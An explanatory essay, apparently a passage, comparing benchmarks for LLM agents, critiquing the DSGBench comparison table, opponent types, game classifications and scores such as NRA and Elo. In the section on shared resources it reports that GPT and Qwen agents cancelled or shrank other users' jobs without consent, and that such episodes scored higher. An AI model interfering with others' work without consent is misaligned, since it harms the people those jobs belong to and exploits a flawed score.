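# Comparing benchmarks for LLM agents: strategic interaction, separate abilities, single decisions and timing

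## The benchmarks and the tables that compare them

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to write. It becomes an LLM agent when it repeatedly receives an observation and chooses an action in an environment, such as a website, a simulated house or a game. To compare models as agents, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of environments and tasks with a rule for scoring what the agents do. Eight benchmarks that appeared between 2023 and 2025 cover much of the range of tasks, from household chores to StarCraft II. The most direct comparison of them is a table of ticks and crosses in the paper on DSGBench, the latest of the eight. Several of the table's marks seem inconsistent with the papers they describe.

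### Agents, environments and episodes

The survey *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents* (Zhu, Zhu et al., 2025) distinguishes agents from chatbots mainly by their environment. A chatbot answers a person's prompts in isolation, while an agent acts on an external system and its actions change what it sees next.

*AgentBoard* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an agent the goal of putting a clean egg in the microwave of a house that exists only as text. The environment is the program that keeps track of where the egg is and whether the fridge is open. When the agent sends the action "open fridge 1", the environment carries it out and returns the observation that the fridge is open and holds an apple, an egg, a lettuce, a pan, a plate and a tomato. The agent must then take the egg, clean it at the sink and put it in the microwave. An episode is one complete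 run, from the start until the agent succeeds or uses up its steps, and its trajectory is the recorded sequence of observations and actions.

Ma and colleagues write this set-up as ⟨g, S, A, O, T⟩, where g is the goal, S the set of states the house can be in, A the set of valid actions and O the set of possible observations. T is the transition function, which gives the next state from the current state and the agent's action. The agent never sees the full state (it learns about the egg only by opening the fridge), so it chooses each action based on the goal and its memory of past observations and actions. This is called a partially observable Markov decision process, and most of the eight papers use some version of it.

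Tic-tac-toe has the same parts, plus a second player. In *GTBench*, Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) have a model play it against a search program or another model. The environment stores the board, shows the position to whoever is to move and places the mark. An episode is one match. The opponent moves between the agent's turns, so the position the agent faces next depends on both players' choices, whereas in the house nothing changes unless the agent acts. Moving first is an advantage, so Duan and colleagues run 50 matches for each pairing and let each side open 25.

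A model produces text, but a game accepts only legal moves, so the two are connected by a harness, which is the set of prompts, memory, parser and tools between the model and the environment. In GTBench, the prompt adapter handles much of this by turning the position into a prompt and extracting a move from the model's reply. A benchmark score therefore depends on both the model and the harness.

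### Three families

AgentBench, AgentGym and AgentBoard are general suites of practical and simulated tasks. Of the three, only AgentBench includes a game against an opponent.

*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 models in eight environments, including a Linux terminal, a database, a web shop and ALFWorld, the simulated house from the egg task. In Aquawar, the only game with an opponent, the model commands a team of fish in a turn-based battle against a baseline program.

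*AgentGym* (Xi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) provides 14 environments with 89 types of task, mainly for training agents. It also includes a test set of 1,160 instructions and thousands of successful trajectories for models to imitate.

AgentBoard has nine tasks with 1,013 problems in total. Agents act in simulated houses and laboratories, text adventures and websites, and use tools such as spreadsheets. Ma and colleagues score how far an agent gets as well as whether it finishes, and they report separate scores for six skills, including memory and planning.

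All three suites include the household task ALFWorld, but their harnesses differ enough that a model's three scores can come from rather different tests. Liu and colleagues ask the model to reason step by step, and they end the run if its history grows too long for the model to take in. Ma and colleagues ask for the action alone and drop the oldest part of the history when space runs out. Xi and colleagues use the ReAct format, in which the model writes a thought before every action.

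The second family is SmartPlay (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2023), a suite of six games: a pair of slot machines, rock-paper-scissors, the Tower of Hanoi, the message-delivery game Messenger, the survival game Crafter and a search task in Minecraft. All are single-player except rock-paper-scissors, where the model faces a scripted opponent that picks its moves with fixed, hidden probabilities. *SmartPlay* grades each game by how much it demands of nine capabilities, such as planning and spatial reasoning.

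The third family consists of multi-player game suites, in which an opponent or partner is the normal case:

- GTBench has ten two-player games, including Connect-4, Kuhn poker (a very small form of poker), a blind auction and the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Models play against conventional programs and against each other.
- For GameBench, Costarelli, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *GameBench*, picked nine board, card and social-deduction games, such as Hive, Santorini and Codenames. They looked for games without published strategy guides, so that models would be less likely to have read good play in their training text. The agents play one another, a random player and people.
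- MAgIC puts a model into five scenarios with several players. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *MAgIC*, use two social-deduction games, a negotiation over shared costs, a three-player prisoner's dilemma and a game about paying into a common pool. Every tested model faces the same opponent model, GPT-4, and receives scores for seven abilities, such as deception and cooperation.
- DSGBench uses larger games. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DSGBench*, combine StarCraft II, Civilization, Street Fighter III, Diplomacy, Werewolf and Stratego, with the game's built-in AI or GPT-4o-mini as the opponent. They convert statistics from the games into scores for five abilities.

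The models in these eight papers date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are outdated. The benchmark designs have aged less, and the DSGBench table compares them.

### The DSGBench table and its revision

In March 2025 Tang and colleagues compared their benchmark with the other seven under five headings:

| Benchmark | Complex game theory | Fine-grained capability metrics | Decision trajectory analysis | Real-time and turn-based | Diverse scenarios |
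|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench | ✘ | ✘ | ✘ | ✔ | ✔ |
| SmartPlay | ✘ | ✘ | ✘ | ✘ | ✘ |
| GameBench | ✔ | ✘ | ✘ | ✘ | ✘ |
| GTBench | ✔ | ✘ | ✘ | ✘ | ✘ |
| MAgIC | ✔ | ✘ | ✘ | ✘ | ✘ |
| AgentBoard | ✘ | ✘ | ✔ | ✘ | ✔ |
| AgentGym | ✘ | ✘ | ✘ | ✔ | ✔ |
| DSGBench | ✔ | ✔ | ✔ | ✔ | ✔ |

The caption names these dimensions without defining them. Going by their names, the first concerns games in which one player's best move depends on what the others do. The second concerns separate scores for separate abilities, and the third concerns the study of decisions made during play. The fourth requires both games that keep moving while the agent chooses and games that wait, and the fifth concerns variety.

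The DSGBench team later revised the paper, and the table changed with it:

| Benchmark | March 2025 | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| GTBench, GameBench, MAgIC | ✔ for complex game theory | ✘ for multi-agent strategic games |
| AgentBoard | ✘ for fine-grained metrics | ✔ for fine-grained metrics |
| SmartPlay | ✘ for diverse scenarios | ✔ for diverse scenarios |
| All eight | A column for real-time and turn-based play | A column for long-horizon planning instead |

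Two of these changes make the table match the papers more closely. AgentBoard has scored partial progress and six skills since 2024, so the first cross was a mistake on almost any reading of "fine-grained". SmartPlay's six games range from slot machines to Minecraft, and it is hard to see why they were rated less diverse than DSGBench's six.

By contrast, the new crosses for GTBench, GameBench and MAgIC seem to conflict with how these benchmarks work. Duan and colleagues define play in GTBench as an exchange between two participants. Costarelli and colleagues describe strategic reasoning benchmarks like GameBench as "inherently multi-agent". MAgIC's prisoner's dilemma has three players, and what each gains or loses depends on what the other two decide. Perhaps the revised heading refers to large strategy games like StarCraft II and Civilization. That would explain the crosses, but then two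 of DSGBench's own games, Werewolf and Street Fighter III, would hardly qualify.

### Tables in which the authors' benchmark comes first

DSGBench is the only benchmark with five ticks in the March 2025 table. Ma and colleagues published a similar comparison in 2024, in which only AgentBoard has all five. Their columns are task diversity, multi-round interaction, partially observable environments, fine-grained progress metrics and analytical evaluation. None of the six other benchmarks has more than two ticks, and none has a tick for fine-grained progress metrics or analytical evaluation.

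AgentBench is the only one of the six that also appears in the DSGBench table. In the AgentBoard table, Ma and colleagues give it ticks for task diversity and partial observability and a cross for multi-round interaction. Yet Liu and colleagues describe all of AgentBench's tasks as multi-turn and estimate that the average number of turns per problem ranges from 5 (the database and the web shop) to 35 (the household). A footnote in the AgentBoard paper explains the cross by saying that AgentBench mixes single-round and multi-round tasks, and that mainly the single-round ones separate open models from each other. That may be a fair criticism of how well AgentBench measures models, but the column heading is about whether a benchmark has multi-round interaction. A reader who skips the footnote will think that AgentBench has no multi-round tasks.

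Xi and colleagues replaced most of the ticks with numbers and short labels. AgentGym still leads in three of the four columns, and it ties with AgentOhana and Pangu-Agent in the other, which shows whether a framework supplies trajectories. AgentGym has 14 environments, against 12 for AgentBoard and 8 for AgentBench, but these totals depend on what counts as an environment. Ma and colleagues say that AgentBoard has nine tasks. Two of these test the use of software tools and contain five smaller environments: weather, films, academic papers, to-do lists and spreadsheets. Counting the five separately gives 12. AgentGym borrows the same five and counts each of them, so its total would be 11 if they were counted as two tasks, as AgentBoard counts them.

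This can happen without bad faith, because authors tend to build a benchmark to add something they think existing ones lack, and then use those missing features as the columns. Their own benchmark then has every feature almost by construction. The habit continues in newer work, with or without a table. *CivBench* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for multiplayer Civilization V by naming three properties (generative, competitive and longitudinal environments) that few benchmarks provide together. Such comparisons are a good guide to what the authors set out to add, but a weaker guide to the older benchmarks, whose authors had other aims and didn't choose the columns.

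### What a tick or a cross leaves out

First, the March 2025 table does not define its criteria. "Diverse scenarios" cannot mean the number of games or tasks, since GTBench has ten and gets a cross, while DSGBench has six and gets a tick. "Decision trajectory analysis" is also unclear. AgentGym gets a cross, although Xi and colleagues store and publish 6,130 trajectories in their basic training set. GTBench gets a cross too, although Duan and colleagues went through 157 turns by hand to classify GPT-4's mistakes. AgentBoard, which has a web panel where researchers can browse an agent's failed runs, gets a tick. Storing, displaying and judging decisions are different services, and someone choosing a benchmark would want to know which one it offers.

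The timing column had a further problem. Its heading joined two properties with "and", so a benchmark made up entirely of turn-based games got a cross even though it had one of the two.

Ticks and crosses also hide differences of degree. AgentBench has one competitive game among its eight environments and SmartPlay has one among six, yet both get a cross for game theory. In the revised table, AgentGym has a tick for long-horizon planning. Its trajectories average between 1.0 rounds, for questions to a database, and 19.9, for simulated science experiments. The games in DSGBench average between 24 decision steps, in Street Fighter III, and 1,270, in Stratego. A single symbol for "long" therefore covers a thousandfold difference. In 2023, Wu and colleagues had already graded planning in SmartPlay on three levels instead: fewer than five steps, five or more, and several goals at once. Their cut-offs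 are arbitrary, but they are stated, so readers can dispute them.

Finally, a tick does not show whether the authors used a feature in their experiments or only offered it in the software. SmartPlay provides up to 20 settings, but Wu and colleagues report results for seven, chosen to save on the cost of querying the models. AgentGym has 14 environments, but its published trajectories come from 11 of them. In the DSGBench caption, Tang and colleagues claim "broader support" for the features in the columns, which describes what the software offers. Their tracking system is meant to record decisions throughout the benchmark, but their results section analyses trajectories only from StarCraft II. For the other five games, the tick means that the tool exists, and the results section gives no example of what it finds.

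## When another player's choices matter

The DSGBench table does not define its "complex game theory" column, but game theory supplies a definition. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a game as a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff function for each player that takes everyone's strategies as input. With two players, u₁(s₁, s₂) is what player 1 earns when player 1 chooses s₁ and player 2 chooses s₂, but player 1 controls only s₁.

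A result can depend on chance or on another player, both outside the agent's control, but only the player has payoffs of its own and therefore a reason to respond to what the agent does. In SmartPlay's slot-machine task, for example, the agent pulls one of two levers, each with a hidden probability of paying out. The machine gains nothing from the result, and the probabilities stay the same whatever the agent does.

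Interdependence means that an agent's best action depends on what other decision-makers do, and theirs on what it does. A benchmark tests this if the opponent can respond to the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) and that ability changes which policy is best. If the opponent cannot respond, the agent faces only a decision problem, even when the rules describe a game.

The prisoner's dilemma shows why the test is about the best policy and not just about payoffs. Two players each cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. Each player's payoff depends on both players' choices, so this is a game. But when they play only once, a selfish player does best by defecting and doesn't need to predict the other's choice.

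### SmartPlay's rock-paper-scissors

In SmartPlay, Wu and colleagues change the task of rock-paper-scissors by having the agent play 50 rounds against a scripted opponent that chooses its moves with fixed probabilities. The agent knows how much each kind of win is worth but must infer those probabilities from play.

Suppose the opponent plays rock half the time, paper 30% of the time and scissors 20%, and that a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. The average earnings per round are then:

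- Paper: 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3
- Rock: 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1
- Scissors: 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2

An agent that always plays paper scores about 15 points over 50 rounds, while one that picks each move a third of the time scores about 0. The task is therefore a three-armed bandit, a problem in which a player tries to find which of three slot-machine levers pays best and keep pulling it. It is slightly easier than a real bandit because the agent sees the opponent's move after every round and can work out what all three choices would have scored, whereas a slot-machine player sees only the result of the lever pulled.

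If the opponent can adapt, it will soon answer paper with scissors, and an agent that keeps playing paper can lose every round from then on. Choosing each move with equal probability, which earned nothing extra before, becomes the safe choice because it averages 0 against any opponent. Since the best policy changes when the opponent adapts, SmartPlay's version, in which the opponent doesn't adapt, is a decision problem.

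The scoring rule supports the same conclusion. Wu and colleagues count how often the agent's move matches the "environment optimal action", as they do for the slot machines. A single best move exists only because the opponent's probabilities are fixed. In 2023 the better of two GPT-4 versions chose it in about 42 of 50 rounds, against 43 for the human players. Wu and colleagues saw models explore first and then exploit the opponent's bias, which suits a slot machine but is risky against an opponent who can notice the pattern and respond. They list the skills involved as reading the rules, following them, understanding odds and learning from interaction, so they did not present the task as a test of game theory. The cross in the DSGBench table is fair on this point.

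### A ladder of opponents

Opponents differ in how far they can respond, and many benchmarks use more than one kind.

| Other side | How it responds to the agent | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| No other player | Not at all | AgentBoard, AgentGym, most of AgentBench, five of SmartPlay's six games |
| Script that ignores the agent | Not at all | SmartPlay's rock-paper-scissors; random players in GTBench, GameBench and AgentBench's card game |
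| Script that reacts | Applies a fixed rule to the current position or the last move | Tit-for-tat in GTBench; the greedy player in AgentBench's card game; probably the built-in AI in DSGBench's games |
| Search program | Looks for a strong reply in each new position | GTBench |
| Fixed language model | Can change course during an episode, but starts afresh in the next | MAgIC (GPT-4), GTBench (GPT-3.5-turbo), DSGBench (GPT-4o-mini), GameBench (other agents) |
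| Opponent that adapts | Can change its policy from one episode to the next | People in GameBench |

In Aquawar, the card game in AgentBench, the other player's choices matter less than one might expect from the word "battle". Each side has four fish, and the side with more fish alive at the end wins. In one of the two stages that Liu and colleagues test, players can also guess the identity of an enemy fish, and a correct guess damages the whole enemy team. The designers gave different fish overlapping skills so that players could conceal which fish they had.

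The appendix of the AgentBench paper describes two opponents for Aquawar, which Liu and colleagues call naive. One picks a random action. The other responds to the state of the battle by going through its options in a fixed order. It attacks all enemies at once if it can, then checks whether it can kill a fish with one hit, then tries its special skills, and otherwise makes a normal attack. Neither is described as drawing conclusions from the agent's moves, so careful concealment may help little. A model can do well by understanding the rules and dealing damage efficiently. Damage also counts directly toward the score, which is 70% win rate and 30% damage dealt.

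AgentBench also includes lateral thinking puzzles, which involve a second language model. The agent must explain a strange story by asking questions, and GPT-3.5-turbo, as host, answers "yes", "no" or "irrelevant". The host has nothing to win or lose, so the puzzles belong with the tasks that have no other player.

A fixed script can make an agent think ahead if it reacts to the agent's moves. In GTBench's repeated prisoner's dilemma, Duan and colleagues use tit-for-tat as the conventional opponent. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the agent's previous move. Suppose mutual cooperation earns each player 3 points, mutual defection earns each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Over five rounds, an agent that always defects earns 5 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 9. An agent that cooperates four times and defects in the last round earns 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 5 = 17. Defecting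 earns more in any single round, but cooperating until the last round earns more in total because the opponent copies each move. An opponent that could adapt would learn to expect the final defection and might defect earlier.

For most of its other games, GTBench uses Monte Carlo tree search as the opponent, which simulates 1,000 continuations from the current position and concentrates on the moves that lead to the best results. It comes close to perfect play in small board games, and the models of 2024 won almost no matches against it in tic-tac-toe, Connect-4, Breakthrough and Nim. Its method never changes, but it has few exploitable weaknesses, so good play against it is usually good play in general. The ladder ranks opponents by how much they can respond, not by how hard they are to beat, so a weak language model can be easier to defeat than a search program one rung below it.

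Language models fall between fixed and adaptive opponents. Within an episode, a model that sees the earlier moves can punish a defector or return a favour. Duan and colleagues found that joint results in the prisoner's dilemma improved over the rounds when the players could see the history, which suggests that the models adjusted. But a model starts the next episode with no memory of the last one, so an agent that finds a trick that works against GPT-4 can use it in every game. None of the eight benchmarks appears to include an opponent program that learns between episodes how to beat the agent.

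### Kinds of game

Opponents are only half of the matter, because the rules also decide which skills an agent needs. Game theorists classify games along several lines:

- **Interests.** In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. In a game of pure coordination, all players want the same outcome. Most situations mix the two, as when a buyer and a seller both want a deal but disagree about the price.
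- **Information.** In chess, both players see everything, while in poker each player's cards are hidden from the others. Duan and colleagues call these complete and incomplete information. Many game theorists keep "incomplete" for cases where players don't know each other's payoffs, and say "imperfect" for hidden cards or moves.
- **Timing of moves.** Players move in turn or at the same time. In a simultaneous game, an agent has to predict the other's move instead of answering it.
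- **Chance.** Dice or a shuffled deck can let a bad decision win and a good one lose.
- **Repetition.** In a repeated game, players can reward or punish earlier behaviour.
- **Number of players.** With three or more, two can side against another, and it may be unclear who caused a bad result.
- **Talk.** If players can exchange messages, they can make promises, share information or lie.

These differences can matter as much as the choice of model. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports language models' average performance in four social dilemmas, which are games like the prisoner's dilemma where selfish choices hurt the group. Without any supporting mechanism, the models' normalised performance was 0.072, about what they would get if everyone defected. It rose to 0.587 with repetition and to 0.801 when the players could make contracts. The same models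 would look far less cooperative on a benchmark that used only the one-shot version.

GTBench's games (two players each) and MAgIC's scenarios (three players each) fit the first five categories as follows:

| Game | Interests | Hidden information | Moves | Chance | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GTBench** | | | | | |
| Tic-tac-toe, Connect-4, Breakthrough, Nim | Opposed | None | In turn | No | No |
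| Pig | Opposed | None | In turn | Dice | No |
| Kuhn poker, liar's dice | Opposed | Cards or dice | In turn | Yes | No |
| Blind auction | Mixed | Bids and what the items are worth to the rival | At once | Yes | No |
| Negotiation | Mixed | What the items are worth to the other player | In turn | Yes | No |
| Iterated prisoner's dilemma | Mixed | None, apart from the current move | At once | No | Yes |
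| **MAgIC** | | | | | |
| Chameleon, Undercover | Opposed sides | Roles and words | In turn | No | No |
| Cost sharing | Mixed | No hidden roles | In turn | No | No |
| Prisoner's dilemma, public good | Mixed | None, apart from the current move | At once | No | Yes |

Some of these entries are debatable. Duan and colleagues list Pig, a dice game, as not zero-sum, although the usual race to a target score has one winner and one loser. Pig also shows how weak interdependence can be. A player rolls as often as it likes and adds up the results, but loses the turn's points if it rolls a 1. Neither player can change the other's points. The opponent's score matters only because a player who is far behind should take more risks than one who is ahead.

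The GTBench paper calls the iterated prisoner's dilemma dynamic in its main text but uses it as an example of a static game in its appendix. Both descriptions make some sense, because players choose at the same time within a round but can react to earlier rounds. Treating timing and repetition as separate properties is clearer.

Players in MAgIC's two social-deduction games compete by talking. In Chameleon, all players but one know a secret word and give clues about it, while the remaining player, the chameleon, tries to blend in. In Undercover, the two sides have slightly different words, and players must work out from the clues which side they are on. Xu and colleagues noticed that one side tended to win each game, so they ran 200 simulations with GPT-4 playing every role and kept 20 word settings per game that gave more even results. In the cost-sharing scenario, three airlines negotiate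 how to divide a fixed airport fee, and each wants to pay little but needs the other two to agree.

In the public good scenario, each of three players decides how much to put into a common pool, which then grows by some factor and is divided equally. If the pool doubles, a coin put in becomes two, and each player receives two thirds of a coin. The player who put it in loses a third of a coin, while the group as a whole gains a coin.

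Xu and colleagues declare the richest player at the end the winner in both the public good game and the prisoner's dilemma. This scoring rule gives a player who cares only about winning no reason to help the group, even when helping would leave everyone richer. When they had GPT-4 first consider how the game looked to each player, its win rate in the public good game rose from 61.9% to 85.7%, but its average payback fell from 175.3 to 144.1. Whether it played better depends on whether the aim is to finish first or to earn the most.

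Both benchmarks lack several kinds of game. Neither has a zero-sum game in which players move at the same time, such as a real version of rock-paper-scissors. Neither has a game with dice or cards for three or more players, or a repeated game with private information, in which a player could gradually learn how often a rival bluffs. They also lack a game of pure coordination, which may be the most important gap in practice because people often want agents to work together towards one goal.

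### Two-by-two games and pure coordination

*TMGBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) includes every type of game in which two players have two options each and rank the four possible outcomes without ties. Each player can rank four outcomes in 24 ways, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 combinations. Swapping the names of a player's two options doesn't change the game, so each game appears four times in this count, leaving 576 ÷ 4 = 144 types. By the same arithmetic, the two players rank the outcomes identically in 6 types and in exactly opposite order in another 6. The other 132 types mix shared and opposed interests, and the prisoner's dilemma, which many studies use, is one of them.

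For each type, Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o write five stories about subjects such as business, law and transport, which people checked. The stories reduce the risk that a model recognises a famous example. Longer tasks combine several games. In some of these tasks, the model must accept a worse result in the first game to get a better one in a second, more important game.

TMGBench involves the least strategic interaction, because the model has no opponent. It reads a description of a game and names any outcomes where neither player would benefit from changing only their own choice. This tests whether a model can analyse a game, which an agent may need to do, but not whether it can cope with an opponent who makes mistakes, bluffs or changes course. The basic version is also close to solved. Qwen3-32B (2025) was right 99% of the time without reasoning step by step, compared with 52%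 for GPT-4o (2024). The combined games remained harder, even for strong models such as o3-mini.

The LLM-Coordination Benchmark by Agashe, Fan and colleagues (2023) covers the missing case of pure coordination, in which all players win or lose together. Its games include Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and must give each other hints, and Overcooked, in which cooks share a kitchen. No player has a reason to deceive, but they can still fail because each has to guess what the other knows and will do next. If two cooks both fetch onions and nobody brings a plate, the soup will be late even though each may have made a sensible choice. Codenames, in GameBench, also involves some coordination, since a player gives clues to a teammate, but the pair competes against another team.

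### Agents that share a resource

In August 2026, Anthropic observed that agents work together well when one can treat another as a tool with defined inputs and outputs, but have trouble when they must treat each other as peers with their own goals. This is becoming a practical problem because people increasingly use their own agents in the same codebase, calendar or booking system.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies how agents act when another player's choices matter, using 77 scenarios in four environments. Each agent acts for one person, and nobody tells the agents to pursue a common goal. Researchers share a budget of tokens (the units of text a model processes), developers share the machines that test their code before a release, patients compete for appointments at a fully booked clinic, and groups of friends order food or book a trip. In one token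 scenario, four researchers have 92 jobs that need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million.

The comparison is between three arrangements. A coordinator is one agent that serves everybody. In a peer-to-peer team, each person has an agent and the agents can exchange messages. In a silent team, each person has an agent but the agents have no direct way to message each other. Paliskara and colleagues chose requests that current models can handle individually, so that a worse group result would reflect poor coordination and not a lack of skill. The table gives results for two Claude models:

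| Environment and score | Coordinator: Opus 5 / Sonnet 5 | Peer-to-peer team: Opus 5 / Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Token budget: value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| Code release: value of merged fixes, as a share of the best possible | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% / 74% | 71% / 65% |

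In the fourth environment, one person makes a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured this request about twice as often as the teams did.

A test of one agent could not have revealed some of the reasons. As token-budget teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank others' jobs without consent about four to seven times per episode, while Opus 5 never did. Episodes with this interference usually scored higher than others of the same scenario, so grading on the group score alone would have rewarded it. In the code-release task, the coordinator merged the more valuable fix first in at least 97% of pairs, while teams of the same models did so in 19% to 49%.

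The coordinator differs from a team both in serving everyone and in having all the information in one place, so this comparison alone can't show how much each difference contributes to the gap. The clinic scenarios help separate the two. When each patient gave all the facts in a single call, the gap between coordinator and team nearly vanished for GPT-5.6-terra and was about four points for Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-sol. When the facts were spread over several calls, the gap was between 8 and 36 points for the five models. Missing information therefore explains much of the gap for some models. It explains less for Opus 5, because in 80% of the cases its team missed, some agent had all the facts by the end.

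The harness also affects how well a team does. In the food and travel tasks, someone had sent the special request to the agent that placed the order in at least 94% of completed team episodes, but the message was in that agent's context when it ordered in only 47% to 67%. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 then honoured the request in 73% of them, compared with 46% when they were rerun without the rule. Some apparent teamwork failures therefore happen because an agent acts before it has read its messages, which software can fix. In the clinic, better instructions raised the Opus 5 team to 95%, above its coordinator. Separate agents don't have to do worse, but they often do when nobody has designed the rules for them.

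Whether agents need to communicate seems to depend on what else they can see. Teams that could not send messages did very badly in the token task, where Opus 5 reached only 7% of the best possible value. In the clinic, silent teams matched or beat teams that could send messages for four of the five models, probably because all agents could read shared notes about the patients. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), an earlier test of agents that share a natural resource, had found communication critical for cooperation.

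A group can also fail because its members are too similar. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) describes an experiment in which travellers choose between roads and traffic depends on everyone's choices. After a shared warning, the agents kept avoiding the less crowded road. Of 240 human participants, 129 had an average travel time below 60 minutes, but no agent did. Avoiding a road after a warning is a plausible response for one traveller, but it makes journeys longer when everyone does it, and copies of one model tend to respond to the same message in the same way. People varied more, which may be why they spread out better.

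*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) provides the cleanest evidence. Groups of nine agents chose between services with limited capacity, and each agent's prompt included a number. In one condition, all nine agents received the same number. In the other, the researchers regrouped the same prompts so that the nine numbers in each group differed. Across all groups, the agents chose each service at nearly the same rate in both conditions, but the groups with different numbers made better use of the capacity. A test that ran the agents one at a time would have found almost no difference between the two conditions.

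## Scores that depend on the opponent

The simplest score for a game with another player is the win rate, the share of matches that an agent wins. It depends on the opponent as much as on the agent. The same chess player could win 90% of games against beginners and 10% against masters. Some benchmarks therefore give every model the same opponent, while others calculate ratings from matches between models.

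### One opponent for every model

In *MAgIC*, the model under test (the challenger) always faces GPT-4 (the defender). The challenger plays seven roles: both sides of Chameleon, both sides of Undercover, and one seat each in the cost-sharing, prisoner's dilemma and public good scenarios. If w₁ to w₇ are its win rates in these roles, its overall win rate is their average:

w = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₇) / 7

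Among the models of 2023 and 2024, o1 came first with 62.1%, ahead of GPT-4-turbo (57.2%), GPT-4 (53.3%) and GPT-3.5-turbo (39.3%). Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Cohere's model scored between 27% and 34%, and Llama-2-70B came last with 26.5%. A second table lists GPT-4 at 58.3%, which would put it ahead of GPT-4-turbo. Xu and colleagues report that their prompting method raises win rates by 6.57 points on average, which is correct only if GPT-4's score is 58.3%.

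With a fixed defender, each new model needs only one set of matches, and all models face the same opposition. But the average combines different measures of winning. In the cost-sharing scenario, the challenger "wins" whenever all three airlines agree, so it could win more often by offering to pay more. In Undercover, the printed formula gives a side three credits for a victory but divides by two credits per game, so a perfect record would score 150%, which is presumably a mistake.

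The score an average player should get is also unclear. If a three-player game has exactly one winner, a challenger as good as the two defenders should win a third of the time. But GPT-4, playing against two copies of itself, won 42.9% of its prisoner's dilemma games and 61.9% of its public good games. Ties may explain part of the difference.

### GTBench's relative advantage

Duan and colleagues score each pairing in GTBench with a measure they call Normalized Relative Advantage (NRA). They add up what each side earned over all matches and calculate:

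NRA = (agent's total − opponent's total) / (agent's total + opponent's total)

In zero-sum games, a win earns 1 point, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. In the other games, such as the auction and the prisoner's dilemma, the score is the total of the game's own rewards.

Suppose an agent wins 30 of 50 matches, draws 5 and loses 15. It earns 32.5 points and its opponent earns 17.5, so its NRA is (32.5 − 17.5) / 50 = 0.30. NRA ranges from −1, for losing every match, to 1, for winning every match. Because each match is worth one point, NRA here equals wins minus losses, divided by the number of matches. An agent with 15 wins and 35 draws would also get 0.30 without losing a match.

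NRA works less well when both players can gain. In one round of a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it gives these scores:

| Agent and opponent | Points | NRA |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 and 3 | 0 / 6 = 0 |
| Both defect | 1 and 1 | 0 / 2 = 0 |
| Agent defects, opponent cooperates | 5 and 0 | 5 / 5 = 1 |
| Agent cooperates, opponent defects | 0 and 5 | −5 / 5 = −1 |

Mutual cooperation gives the best joint result and mutual defection the worst, but both give an NRA of 0, and only exploitation earns a positive score. Over several rounds, NRA can rank a player with fewer points above one with more. In the five-round match against tit-for-tat described earlier, an agent that always defects earns 9 points and its opponent earns 4, for an NRA of 5/13 = 0.38. An agent that cooperates until the last round earns 17 and its opponent earns 12, for an NRA of 5/29 = 0.17.

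Duan and colleagues don't report the rewards for their own prisoner's dilemma, which are probably 5, 3, 1 and 0 or something similar. Their prompt describes prison terms: one year each if both players stay silent, two years each if both testify, and, if only one testifies, none for that player and three for the silent partner. These terms don't match the paper's regret values, which measure how much more a player would have earned by choosing differently. Regret is 2 for staying silent when the partner is silent, and 1 for staying silent when the partner testifies. Payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 give exactly these values (5 − 3 and 1 − 0), while the prison terms would give 1 in both cases.

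The choice of scale doesn't affect the problem with cooperation, since equal results score 0 either way. But NRA needs non-negative rewards. If each year in prison counted as −1, a player who went free while the partner served three years would have the best possible result but score 3 / (−3) = −1, the lowest possible score.

### GTBench's results from 2024

All the models scored −1 against tree search in GTBench's four deterministic games with no hidden information, over 50 matches per pairing. Taken literally, this means they lost every match, even at tic-tac-toe, where a careful player can always force a draw.

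Against GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 averaged 0.13 over all games and 0.09 in the deterministic ones. GPT-4 therefore looked slightly better than average against GPT-3.5-turbo, although it had looked very weak against the other opponent in similar games.

In most games with chance or hidden information, the models scored close to 0 against the conventional programs, and GPT-4 beat tree search at Kuhn poker. Duan and colleagues describe the models as competitive in these games. The results fit that description, but it may overstate the models' skill, because luck helps a weaker player win more often, which pulls NRA towards 0. Liar's dice was an exception, with scores near −1. This version uses only two dice, which leaves less room for luck.

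The choice of games also affects the averages. Without Breakthrough, CodeLlama-34b's average against GPT-3.5-turbo rises from −0.01 to 0.08 and Llama-3-70b's falls from 0.04 to −0.01, which puts CodeLlama-34b ahead.

### Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings

When many agents play each other, a rating system can turn the results into one number per agent. Elo, which comes from chess, predicts the result of a match from the difference between two ratings. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score is:

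E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Players with equal ratings each expect 0.5, and a player who is 400 points ahead expects 10/11, or about 0.91. After the match, A's rating changes according to how far the actual score S_A (1, 0.5 or 0) differs from the expected one:

new R_A = R_A + K × (S_A − E_A)

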